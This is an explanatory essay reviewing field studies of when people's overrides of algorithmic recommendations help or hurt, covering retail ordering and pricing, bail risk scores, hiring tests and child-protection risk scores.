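Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2007) studied why managers in five supermarkets changed the orders generated by stocking software, in a study published in 2010 as *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*. Across 19,417 combinations of item and store, managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter, earlier ones. The amount they moved depended on features such as shelf space, case size relative to average demand, and the system's error in estimating seasonal demand. The researchers concluded that managers were allowing for the cost of handling goods in the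 shop and the extra sales from better-stocked shelves, both of which the system left out.

Handling costs make it hard to separate the manager's interests from the chain's. Avoiding work at busy times suits the manager, but it can also suit the chain, which pays for staff time. In the notation of the first section, the system was maximising the wrong payoff, r, because it left out labour, and the managers may not have had more private information, U. An override would serve only the manager if its costs fell on the chain, for example if early orders left more food to go stale. The evidence on motives is indirect, since the researchers inferred them from patterns in the orders.

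The chain could also learn from these overrides without keeping them. Van Donselaar and colleagues built a method that adjusted the system's orders as the managers did. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar average level of stock. Once a developer knows what the managers are correcting for, and the company has data on it, the managers may no longer need to step in.

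For some decisions, it makes sense to have software copy people's habits and still keep the people. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes an algorithm that imitates how each salesperson has priced past orders and applies the pattern consistently. The salespeople could interpret cues that nobody could code. In a field experiment and simulations, the company could earn more by combining them with the algorithm than by using either alone.

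### Overrides that add only noise

After a product sold out, managers at an upmarket supermarket chain tended to order less of it than the system proposed. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* attributes this to censorship bias, the tendency to treat recorded sales as if they were demand. Cutting the next order makes another stockout more likely.

Habit can have a similar effect. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara, where pricing software had raised revenue by almost 6 percent in a 2008 pilot. When Zara introduced the software more widely in 2010, managers often stuck to their old rule of thumb, which was based on how quickly stock would run out rather than on revenue.

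Zara later added the software's revenue estimate to the screen, but this alone made no significant difference. When it also added a reference point that made the estimate easier to interpret, the rate at which franchise managers followed the recommendations rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4 percent. The clearer screen didn't remove any private information the managers had, so at least some of their earlier overrides probably hadn't depended on such information.

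### Discounts at Zalando

At the European online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who each specialise in a part of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace it with a larger one. They may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they set the same discount in every country, so in one respect the algorithm's prices are more local than theirs.

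*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which Zalando blocked some of these overrides. To limit the risk, the first experiment covered only the half of the overrides that looked worst when the company compared its profit margin forecasts at the manager's price and the algorithm's price. It included about 32,000 products in 12 countries and ran for 15 days without the category managers' knowledge. Blocking their discounts raised prices by about 30 percent and cut sales by 65 percent, but profit rose by 237 percent. The profit increase is so large partly because the sample mixed profitable and loss-making items, so the total profit it was measured against was small.

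The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, regardless of the forecasts. The table shows how profit changed on the items that managers had discounted.

| Overrides blocked | Change in profit | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worse-rated half | +237% | Yes |
| Second experiment: all | −13% | No |
| Second experiment: worse-rated half | +11% | No |
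| Second experiment: better-rated half | −32% | Yes |

Zalando could therefore predict, at least roughly, which overrides were worth keeping. Huelden and colleagues believe the algorithm was kept from setting those prices itself by guardrails that managers can exceed, such as a limit on how much a price can change in a week. If so, some of the managers' value came from their freedom to exceed those limits, and not from information the algorithm lacked. Zalando might get part of the same benefit by loosening the limits, though it would lose the manager's second opinion, which makes a drastic discount safer.

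Both experiments were also short. Fashion stock loses value as the season passes, so a discount that reduces profit this fortnight may prevent a larger discount later.

### Heatwaves, office parties and lost shipments

*Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) studies a Chinese chain that gave managers recommended orders in some shops and left others unchanged. According to Chong, in *Digitally-assisted empowerment* (2026), the time managers spent on ordering fell from 72 minutes a day to about 45. They still departed from the recommendations, for example to order more drinks in a heatwave or to allow for local tastes. Shops in business districts also sell large quantities of snacks and drinks for company events. The system could get information about heatwaves from a weather forecast, but someone would have to tell it about a company event.

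People can improve on a system even without private information. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants placed orders with the help of a language model, which had a recommendation from a conventional ordering formula. The formula recommended ordering too little when shipments were lost, because it still counted them as on their way. The language model sometimes failed to detect this and followed the formula, and participants then raised the order. The model could have detected the loss from the records it had, so a more capable model might make that correction itself.

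## Judges who override bail risk scores

A court can't easily test the value of its judges' overrides by ignoring some at random, as a retailer can with its merchants' overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) instead uses decisions that 62 bail judges had already made in a large city in the eastern United States. The city was one of the first in the country to give its judges a computed risk score.

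A bail judge decides whether an arrested person goes home or stays in jail until the case ends. The law in this city directs judges to release most people and lets them consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, which means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime. The score estimates the same risk, so one can compare its accuracy with the judges'.

### What the judge sees and the score leaves out

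The scoring tool adds up points for factors such as age, previous arrests and convictions, pending charges and probation. It converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for a new arrest, about 16 percent of cases, and release for everyone else.

The judge receives the scores in a report that also contains facts the tool does not use, including details of the charges, the defendant's race and sex, and whether the defendant has a home and a telephone. A court officer can add warnings. In one sample report, the defendant was homeless and charged with endangering children, and the officer had noted signs of mental illness and a possible threat to a victim, a witness or the community.

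These facts are private information, but most of them are neither tacit nor hard to record. They are on the same sheet of paper as the score. Judges generally decided from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to read a defendant's face or manner.

Between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges decided 37,855 cases. They detained 12 percent of the people the tool recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

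### Outcomes that nobody could observe

These overrides are hard to evaluate because judges jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released. No one can observe whether those people would have missed court or committed a crime if released, so researchers can't directly compare misconduct under the judges' decisions with misconduct under the algorithm's. They call this the selective labels problem.

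Suppose the algorithm would release 100 people, but judges released 80 of them and jailed the other 20. Of the 80 released, 12 (15 percent) committed misconduct. If 2 of the 20 in jail would also have committed misconduct, the algorithm's true rate is 14 percent, and if 8 would have, it is 20 percent. The observed 15 percent is correct only if the people in jail would have committed misconduct at the same rate as those released. Angelova and colleagues calculated that, with no assumption about the people in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 percent.

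Judges also differ in strictness. Some released just over 70 percent of defendants and others more than 95 percent. A strict judge who releases only the safest people should see less misconduct than a lenient judge of equal skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

Δ(j) = M(j) − A(r(j))

M(j) is the misconduct rate among people released by judge *j*, and r(j) is the share of defendants that judge released. A(r) is the misconduct rate if the share *r* of defendants with the lowest risk scores were released instead. The difference, Δ(j) = M(j) − A(r(j)), is positive if the judge's discretion made the decisions less accurate. A judge who ranks defendants by risk in the same order as the algorithm, but is stricter or more lenient, has a Δ of zero.

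M(j) comes directly from court records, but A(r) includes the missing outcomes, so the economists had to estimate it. They used the court's rota, which ran day and night. Within a given shift and period, defendants were assigned to judges almost at random, so each judge saw people with about the same average risk. If one judge had released everybody below a certain score, that judge's records would give the average risk of the whole group.

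Where no judge had released everyone below the cut-off, the economists plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's defendants below the cut-off against the share of them the judge had released. They fitted a straight line through the points and used it to estimate the misconduct rate at a release rate of 100 percent. They repeated this for other cut-offs.

| Share of defendants the algorithm releases | Estimated misconduct among them |
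|---|---|
| 69.4% | 11.5% |
| 79.9% | 13.0% |
| 84.5% (the tool's own cut-off) | 13.8% |
| 92.1% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 14.7% |

A judge who released 80 percent of defendants and saw misconduct from 16 percent of those released would have a Δ of about 3 percentage points. This judge would also have done worse than releasing defendants at random, which gives the average misconduct rate for all defendants, 14.7 percent, whatever share is released.

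The estimate is reliable only if the line continues in the same direction beyond the release rates of the judges in the data. If lenient judges were also better at spotting risk, the line would be too low at a 100 percent release rate, and the algorithm would look better than it is. Angelova and colleagues report that good and bad judges were spread evenly across the range of release rates, which makes this less of a concern.

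### Most judges did worse

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rates, an increase of about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. 69 percent did worse than a lottery. The 2.4 points and the 69 percent come from the working paper. The abstract of the version that Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 gives the same 90 and 10 percent split and describes most judges' overrides as no better than random.

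The 90 percent figure is more reliable than the share of judges who did worse than a lottery. When the economists estimated the missing outcomes in other ways, the 90 percent figure stayed between 87 and 98 percent, while the lottery figure ranged from 41 to 92 percent.

The lottery result is sensitive to small errors in the estimated misconduct rate for all defendants. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those committed misconduct. For the average over all defendants to be 14.7 percent, only about 9 percent of the people in jail would have committed misconduct if released. That is lower than the 14 percent rate among the low-scoring defendants the judges released. Judges may really have chosen that badly. But the 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, and if the true average is one point higher, the 9 percent becomes about 15.

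The estimate that 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm is also somewhat uncertain. The raw figure was 24 percent, but the economists lowered it because judges with few cases can look good by luck. The estimate has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the data can't quite rule out that no judge beat the algorithm. Judges do seem to differ in skill, though, since those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

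The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

### What the better judges did differently

To find out what separated good judges from bad ones, Angelova and colleagues compared 43 judges who had at least a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the algorithm with the remaining 19, whom they call "high-skill", although that group can include judges who probably did slightly worse than the algorithm. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores, and for people who looked similar in the data the algorithm used.

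The economists then trained a model to imitate each group's release decisions from X, the data that both the judges and the algorithm had. Such a model applies the group's usual habits consistently but leaves out the judges' reading of the particular case. They trained a second pair of models that also used facts from the report that the algorithm lacked, such as homelessness or the officer's warnings. The table shows how misconduct differed from the algorithm's at the same release rates, in percentage points.

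| | Stronger 19 judges | Weaker 43 judges |
|---|---|---|
| The judges themselves | −1.54 | +3.47 |
| Imitation using the algorithm's data | +0.20 | +0.72 |
| Imitation also using other facts in the report | +0.13 | +0.95 |

The stronger judges did about 1.7 points better than the first imitation of them, and the weaker judges did about 2.8 points worse than theirs. When the stronger judges departed from habit, they tended to have a good reason. The weaker judges would have done better to follow their own habits mechanically. (The gap between the groups is probably somewhat exaggerated, since the economists sorted the judges by the same results that the table compares.)

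Angelova and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in how they use private information. That is plausible, but it remains unclear what the stronger judges knew. Adding the other facts from the report improved the imitation of these judges by only 0.07 points, far too little to explain their advantage. They may have noticed details of the charge in the report that a list of yes-or-no facts leaves out, or learned something at the hearing.

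Part of their advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from better prediction. Among defendants with the same score, the stronger judges were 9 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment, 13 points more likely to order supervision, and 10 points less likely to demand money for release. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, a judge who orders them will get better results without being better at telling who is dangerous. Choosing the right condition also takes knowledge of the defendant, which a score that only ranks people by risk can't use.

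The weaker judges gave weight to some of the wrong facts. An out-of-state address reduced a defendant's chance of release by 9 points with the weaker judges and by 3 points with the stronger ones, although Angelova and colleagues found that it was not an especially good predictor of misconduct. A violent charge involving an adult did predict misconduct, but it reduced the chance of release by only 2 points with the weaker judges, compared with more than 4 with the stronger ones.

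### What the judges said they considered

The economists also asked judges how much 19 factors mattered to them when deciding whether to set money bail. Of the 28 who answered, 11 belonged to the stronger group. Seven of those 11 gave above-median importance to mental health, compared with 4 of the 17 weaker judges. Eight of the stronger judges and 6 of the weaker ones did the same for the defendant's financial resources. The groups reported similar views on the factors the algorithm already used, such as previous convictions.

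The working paper also reports that weaker judges placed far more importance on race. This finding rests on two judges in the weaker group and none in the stronger, and most judges rated race 1 or 2 on a scale of 5. Some judges may also have been reluctant to admit using race.

Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on relevant factors, for example by considering what a defendant can afford before setting money bail. They also suggest giving judges regular feedback about released people who went on to commit misconduct. This could help, but judges who hear only about failures may learn to detain more people instead of getting better at choosing whom to release. They would also need to hear about the people who came back to court.

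### After a violent case

The clearest example of noise comes from cases unrelated to the defendant. Occasionally, a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge. The case is memorable, but it contains almost no information about the next defendant.

Judges' release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the following four shifts, returning to normal by the fourth. The extra detentions mostly affected people the algorithm rated low-risk, and misconduct among those still released did not detectably fall. Non-white defendants' chance of release dropped by 10 points, while white defendants' chance hardly changed.

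The weaker judges accounted for the drop. Their release rate fell by 5.6 points, while the stronger judges' rate rose by an insignificant 0.2. The difference between the groups narrowly misses the usual standard for significance (p = 0.064). These are false exceptions of the kind Meehl warned about, and the supposed reason for them wasn't a fact about the defendant.

### Aims other than prediction

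Judges consider more than risk when they make bail decisions. A judge might knowingly release a riskier defendant who would otherwise lose a job or the care of a child, and that judge would look unskilled in this study.

The objection is stronger at other stages of a case. As Arnold, Dobbie and Yang explain in *Racial bias in bail decisions* (2018), a sentencing judge has to balance aims such as retribution and mercy, which are hard to measure. Bail judges in this city are not allowed to pursue such aims. Most of them therefore did worse than the algorithm at the task the law gave them, even if some were trying to do something else.

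Angelova and colleagues also tested whether other aims could explain the results. If the weaker judges cared mainly about preventing violence, they should have done well on violent crime alone, but 94 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm on that measure. The figure was 76 percent for missed court dates alone, and 91 percent when more harmful offences were given more weight.

A judge might instead favour a certain kind of defendant, so the economists repeated the analysis within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. At least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. The less accurate judges did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness either. About a third of all judges had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among people of equal risk, and more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

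These tests can't detect case-by-case mercy. A judge who releases a few parents of young children in every group would still appear to be a poor predictor. In the survey, 18 of the 28 judges gave above-median importance to whether a defendant had children, and 20 did so for employment. They may have used these facts to predict who would return to court, which the law allows, or as reasons for leniency, which it doesn't.

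Judges may also want to avoid blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases, apparently because judges face less blame for a bad decision if they followed a recommendation. Fear of blame could also explain why judges became stricter after a violent case, and an override made for that reason is not evidence about the defendant.

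### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hiring managers can also overrule a score, and they have good reason to think they know something it misses, since they meet the applicants. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test scored applicants by colour, but managers could still hire someone with a red score if they thought the person would suit the job. People with green scores stayed 11 percent longer than those with middling ones, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Testing vs. Discretion*.

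An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring* reports that the hiring test led new workers to stay about 15 percent longer across 131 locations. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often overruled the test hired workers who left sooner. If managers had mainly been using valuable private information, those who overruled the test more should have made better hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled it because of bias or mistakes.

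Like the court, the firms had missing outcomes, because nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Comparing managers by how long all their hires from similar applicant pools stayed avoids much of this problem. But length of service is an incomplete measure of a good hire, and a manager might reasonably prefer a better worker who leaves after a year.

Frequent overriding was a warning sign among these managers, but it did not reliably identify the weaker judges. A cap on overrides might therefore suit the firms better than the court, where it would restrict good and bad judges alike.

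### Who should keep the power to override

If the court had to choose one rule for all its judges, the average result would favour the algorithm. A more sophisticated algorithm trained on the same data would have reduced misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points, and an estimated 95 percent of judges did worse than it. But if some judges do beat the algorithm, a single rule would prevent the court from using what they know.

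The court could not have used seniority to identify those judges, because judges with above-median experience were no more likely than others to be in the stronger group. Having a law degree or having worked as a prosecutor made no significant difference either. Former police officers did worse, with defendant misconduct about 2.5 points higher relative to the algorithm, but a group difference is a crude basis for judging any one of them.

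A judge's past results are a better guide to how well later overrides will turn out. If a judge's decisions in earlier cases led to an estimated 1 percentage point more defendant misconduct than the algorithm's would have, those in later cases led to 0.69 points more, on average. A court could use such records to decide which judges' overrides take effect directly and which need a second opinion, but it would need a lot of data. Even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues considered most individual estimates too imprecise to rely on. An organisation with five managers who each make twenty hires a year would have far too few decisions to do this.

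Another option is to give the algorithm the information that the stronger judges use. Angelova and colleagues recommend this, but someone would first have to identify that information, since the facts they took from the reports explain so little. A language model that read each report in full might find more.

Handing over the decision also means accepting the algorithm's cut-off, which the study does not test because it gives the algorithm each judge's own release rate. The cut-off mattered in a randomised trial of a different risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin, analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025). Showing the score to a judge did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and following the score alone would have produced worse decisions. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though models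 have improved considerably since then.

The Dane County score recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, so following the score would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. Ben-Michael and colleagues did not compare the score and the judge at equal release rates, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that an algorithm can rank defendants better than most judges. An algorithm that ranks defendants better can still lead to worse decisions if its designers set the cut-off too strictly.

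## Child-protection workers and the family risk score

Most bail judges did worse than their risk score. Child-protection workers are also free to ignore their score, but experiments suggest that they decide better with it than without it, and perhaps better than the score would alone. One likely reason is that the score leaves out what a caller has just reported, which is the newest evidence in each case.

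American child-protection agencies receive about four million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect. Staff have only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to the family. They can't visit everyone, and a visit can be traumatic even for a family that has done nothing wrong. But if they wrongly decide against a visit, the child may be hurt again or killed. Grimon and Mills (2026) calculated in *Better Together?* that most Californian children confirmed as victims for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

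### The call and the records

In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, three-quarters of reports come from people legally required to make them, such as teachers, police officers and doctors. The reports describe a current concern. For example, one was about a caregiver whom police arrested for drunk driving after a crash with an unrestrained child in the car. This is local knowledge, but little of it is tacit, because the caller can state it and a hotline worker writes it down.

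A statistical model of past cases estimates the chance that the agency will take the child into foster care within two years, and converts that chance to a risk score from 1 to 20. In Colorado, a score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5 percent, 15 meant 14 percent, and 20 meant 48 percent. The model uses several hundred facts, and most of its accuracy comes from those about the household's previous contact with child protection. It can't use the current allegation, because the agency doesn't upload the text of new reports to the state's servers.

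In the notation of the first section, the records are X and the call is U. A child with no history may therefore get a low score even when the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A child from a family with a long history may get a high score even when the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. The score also doesn't measure whether another visit would help. The agency had already investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children during the previous year.

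### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a similar tool in August 2016. It made one prediction about foster care and one about future reports for each child, and showed the call worker the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, but a worker could still close the case with a supervisor's approval. The county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) describes the score as one part of a wider risk assessment over which its screeners always have discretion.

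The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero, so the tool could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as an experiment that nobody could ethically run on purpose. They recalculated the score each family should have had and compared it with the score the worker saw. Most of the scores workers saw were right or nearly right. The study excluded families already under investigation and calls that the law required the county to investigate, since workers had no choice about those.

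Workers did not simply follow the tool, or they would have investigated families with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not the score was correct. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because the county then offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

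Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases labelled mandatory and 57 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They didn't treat the label as an order, but the difference between the two figures is weak evidence that they could recognise a mistaken one. A later version of the study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, included only 41 mislabelled cases, so a rate of 57 percent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

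The later version also found signs of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. Workers seemed more likely to investigate a family if the tool had wrongly labelled the case mandatory, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the study's strict standard for significance. If the effect is real, one cause may be that closing a labelled case required a supervisor's approval and so took more effort than investigating it.

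### Correct records or tacit knowledge

These results show that workers used information other than the score, but not that they noticed the fault. Fogliato and colleagues found that the errors did not occur at random. Workers investigated families with underestimated scores more often than families whose correct scores were just as high. If workers had only corrected for the error, the two rates would have been equal, so the affected families were probably riskier in ways that even the correct score did not measure.

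Some of what the workers knew was codified in the county's records, which contained the correct history. A worker who looked up a family might find several earlier reports that the tool had counted as zero. The tool would have had that information too once engineers repaired it. Workers also had the caller's account, which the tool would have lacked even when working properly. The study can't separate the effect of the call from the effect of the records.

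Tacit knowledge may have helped workers interpret what they found. Many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they were used to reading the original records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with a score in front of them will develop the same ability. The county's data can't show this, and nobody measured how much the workers' experience contributed.

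The Allegheny case is therefore better evidence for giving people independent access to the facts than for the value of tacit knowledge. A worker who received only the score and a summary of its inputs could not have found the missing history. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the inputs might have helped workers detect the fault, but it might also have persuaded them that they didn't need to check the original records.

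This study mostly measures accuracy as agreement with the corrected score, which can also be wrong about a child. The data on services provide a partial check, but only for families that workers chose to investigate.

The workers' use of other information also narrowed differences in investigation rates between groups. After the tool's introduction, they investigated 62 percent of calls involving Black children and 53 percent of other calls. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that a rule based on the score alone, with the same overall rate of investigation, would have produced rates of 66 and 51 percent. The workers investigated 58 percent of calls involving children in poorer neighbourhoods and 57 percent of other calls, whereas the score alone would have produced rates of 65 and 54 percent. Automating the decision would therefore have changed who received a visit, although the narrower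 gaps don't prove that the workers chose the right families.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills tested whether a risk score helps children by randomizing whether workers saw it. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and included 4,681 children from 2,832 reports. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers reviewed the new reports. One person read the allegation aloud while others looked up the family's history and took notes. A team member, usually the supervisor, then checked the tool, which displayed a score for about half of the households. The team talked until everyone agreed on what to do. Workers didn't have to use the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

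The main outcomes came from hospital records for the whole state, which cover children whether or not the agency visited them. The trial therefore largely avoids the missing outcomes that made the bail judges hard to evaluate.

Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a fall of 0.034 admissions per child from an average of 0.166. This estimate is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.068, and the data are consistent with effects from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. Earlier versions of the study reported a fall of 29 percent.

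A broader measure of harm gives somewhat firmer evidence. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries, exposure to drugs and diagnosed maltreatment, into an index of harm. Giving workers access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the difference between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not. The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance but not how to combine them, though most other methods gave similar results. The share of children with extremely high harm fell from 1.5 percent to about 0.6 percent, but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

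The software that assigned families to groups also made errors. The researchers had to drop 238 children whose original assignment was lost, and 80 others moved from the group without scores to the group with them. If none of those 80 had later suffered harm, the estimated effect on the index would shrink to 0.041 and no longer be statistically significant (p = 0.101).

### Better choices without more investigations

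Teams investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the score, and they didn't visit high-scoring children more often when they had it. The improvement came from choosing differently among children with similar scores.

Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the score, although this result falls just short of the usual standard for significance. Random assignment made the cases with and without the score alike at the start, and these children received no investigation that could have changed their outcomes. Less harm would therefore mean that teams who saw the score were better at recognising who was safe. Investigators, who did not normally see the score themselves, also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen it, compared with 6 percent when the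 team had not.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. They looked for signs of this in the discussion notes. With the score, the share of notes that mentioned siblings, other children or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points from 59.2 percent. The share with words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose by 4.3 points from 65.1 percent.

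This evidence is only suggestive. The words about time include "history" and "previous", so teams may have been spending more time on records the score already summarised. The notes also vary in detail, and a word count can't establish that a discussion improved. Even a meaningless number might have reminded teams to consider the family's past, a possibility Grimon and Mills accept they can't rule out.

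The pattern of benefits fits their explanation better. Almost all the reduction in harm was in complicated cases, such as those whose notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear". It was also concentrated in cases that took at least 15 minutes to discuss and among children with a recent hospital visit. In simple cases, teams probably had enough time to consider both the history and the call without help.

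Recordings from another Colorado county are less encouraging. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of discussions about 207 reports in Douglas County, where only some teams had access to a score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on history and lacked context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two instances in which workers changed a decision because of a high score, and the larger trial that included these recordings found modest effects.

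The workers were right that the score lacked context, but people could give the same reason for ignoring a correct score. We also can't tell from the transcripts what a team would have overlooked without the score, so it may have affected what teams noticed. Grimon and Mills note that the pandemic disrupted the Douglas County trial and that the trial was too small to detect effects on children's later outcomes. The trial also assigned the score by team and day, so a family reported again could move from one group to the other.

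### Estimating what the score would do alone

The Colorado trial couldn't legally include a group in which the score alone determined the decisions. State law requires the agency to investigate some allegations whatever the score, and doesn't allow it to investigate a family because of a score alone. The trial can therefore show directly that workers did better with the score than without it, but comparing workers who have the score with the score alone requires a simulation.

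Grimon and Mills considered what would have happened to the children whose teams had not seen a score if the agency had instead investigated the 30 percent of them with the highest scores. The table shows how they estimated the harm each child would have suffered in that case.

| | Score would investigate | Score would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Harm in the hospital records | Same harm as in the records, assuming that losing the visit does no damage |
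| Workers did not investigate | Harm in the records minus an assumed benefit from a visit | Harm in the records |

In the bottom left cell, the estimate is

estimated harm = max(y − R, H)

where y is the child's recorded harm, R is the assumed benefit of a visit, and H is the lowest possible value of the index, for a child with none of the relevant hospital visits. If y is 0.8 and R is 0.5, the estimate is 0.3. The top right cell favours the score, because it assumes that children lose nothing when the agency cancels a visit that workers thought necessary.

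Despite this advantage, when the assumed benefit of a visit was below 1 standard deviation, the simulated score did slightly worse than workers who could see the score, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the assumed benefit was larger, the two performed about equally well. For comparison, the gap in harm between children who entered foster care and other children was about half a standard deviation.

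This is some of the best field evidence for complementarity, but the comparison with the score alone is less secure than the comparison with workers alone, which comes from a randomised trial. The comparison with the score alone comes from a simulation that assumes, among other things, that a visit helps every child by the same amount. If visits help high-scoring children more than others, the simulation could underestimate what the score would achieve alone.

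The simulation also tests only this score, which predicts foster care rather than hospital visits and omits the allegation. Grimon and Mills calculate that an imaginary system with perfect knowledge of later harm would beat the workers if visits to families had large benefits. A real system that could read the call would perform better than this score and worse than the imaginary system, but nobody knows by how much.

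The paper also covers a milder form of automation, in which the highest scores automatically lead to an investigation. Teams without access to the score missed some children in serious danger. Children with a score of 20 whom those teams did not investigate had later harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the figure was 0.1, although the difference is uncertain (p = 0.070). Showing teams the score seems to have achieved most of what automatic investigations would have achieved, without the extra investigations.

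The combination of workers and score may also have been fairer. Teams that could not see the score were 19 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children with the same score. Access to the score brought the rate for low-scoring Black children close to that for other low-scoring children. These findings are fragile because the trial included only 170 Black children. Relying on the score alone, however, would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did.

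### Closer agreement with the score in Northampton County

A second randomised trial found a benefit but a different pattern of decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Some supervisors' cases came with a score alongside the usual records. With the score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care or receive services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

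Both trials found that a score can help children while people keep the final decision, but it helped in different ways. In Northampton, decisions moved towards the score, which suggests that supervisors had been underusing records they already had. In Colorado, teams visited high-scoring children no more often than before, and the gain seems to have come from combining the score with other information. The Northampton result alone doesn't show that supervisors have private information, because a model that uses the records better than they do would be enough to explain it.

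The outcomes also differ. The Colorado trial found no significant change in repeat reports, and Grimon and Mills consider such reports a noisy measure of harm because they depend on who happens to notice a child and decide to call. A fall in reports could mean that children are safer, but it could also partly reflect the larger number in foster care, who no longer live in the home that prompted the first report. Baron and colleagues compared supervisors with and without a score, so their experiment, like the Colorado trial, did not directly test the score acting alone.

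The county had earlier relied less on human judgment when using its tool. According to the local news report *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*, front-line screeners did not see the score. When they decided against an investigation, a supervisor ran the case through the tool and did not have to read the file if the score was between 1 and 8. A screener had already considered the report, but no second check by a person was required for families with little recorded history, for whom the score is based on the least information.

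### Design features that may explain the results

Grimon and Mills credit part of the Colorado result to the way the agency introduced the tool. Workers knew what went into the score. Before the trial, they practised on examples in which following the score would have been wrong, and supervisors interviewed at the end still remembered that it summarised only a family's history. People can correct for a missing fact only if they know it is missing. A team that believed the score already included the allegation might count the allegation twice or ignore it.

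Use of the score was also voluntary. Workers usually looked at it, though they faced no penalty for ignoring it. Allegheny's approval rule put more pressure on workers to investigate high-scoring families, and the possible signs of automation bias in that county appeared in cases subject to the rule. The comparison is only weak evidence, since the counties differed in many other ways and neither study varied the rule at random.

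Group discussion may help because one worker can point out a fact that another has missed, and anyone who wants to dismiss a score has to give colleagues a reason. Larger teams in Colorado had somewhat bigger reductions in some disparities, but Grimon and Mills could not show that these teams protected children better. A team also doesn't seem to be essential, since individual call workers in Allegheny recognised families whose scores were too low.

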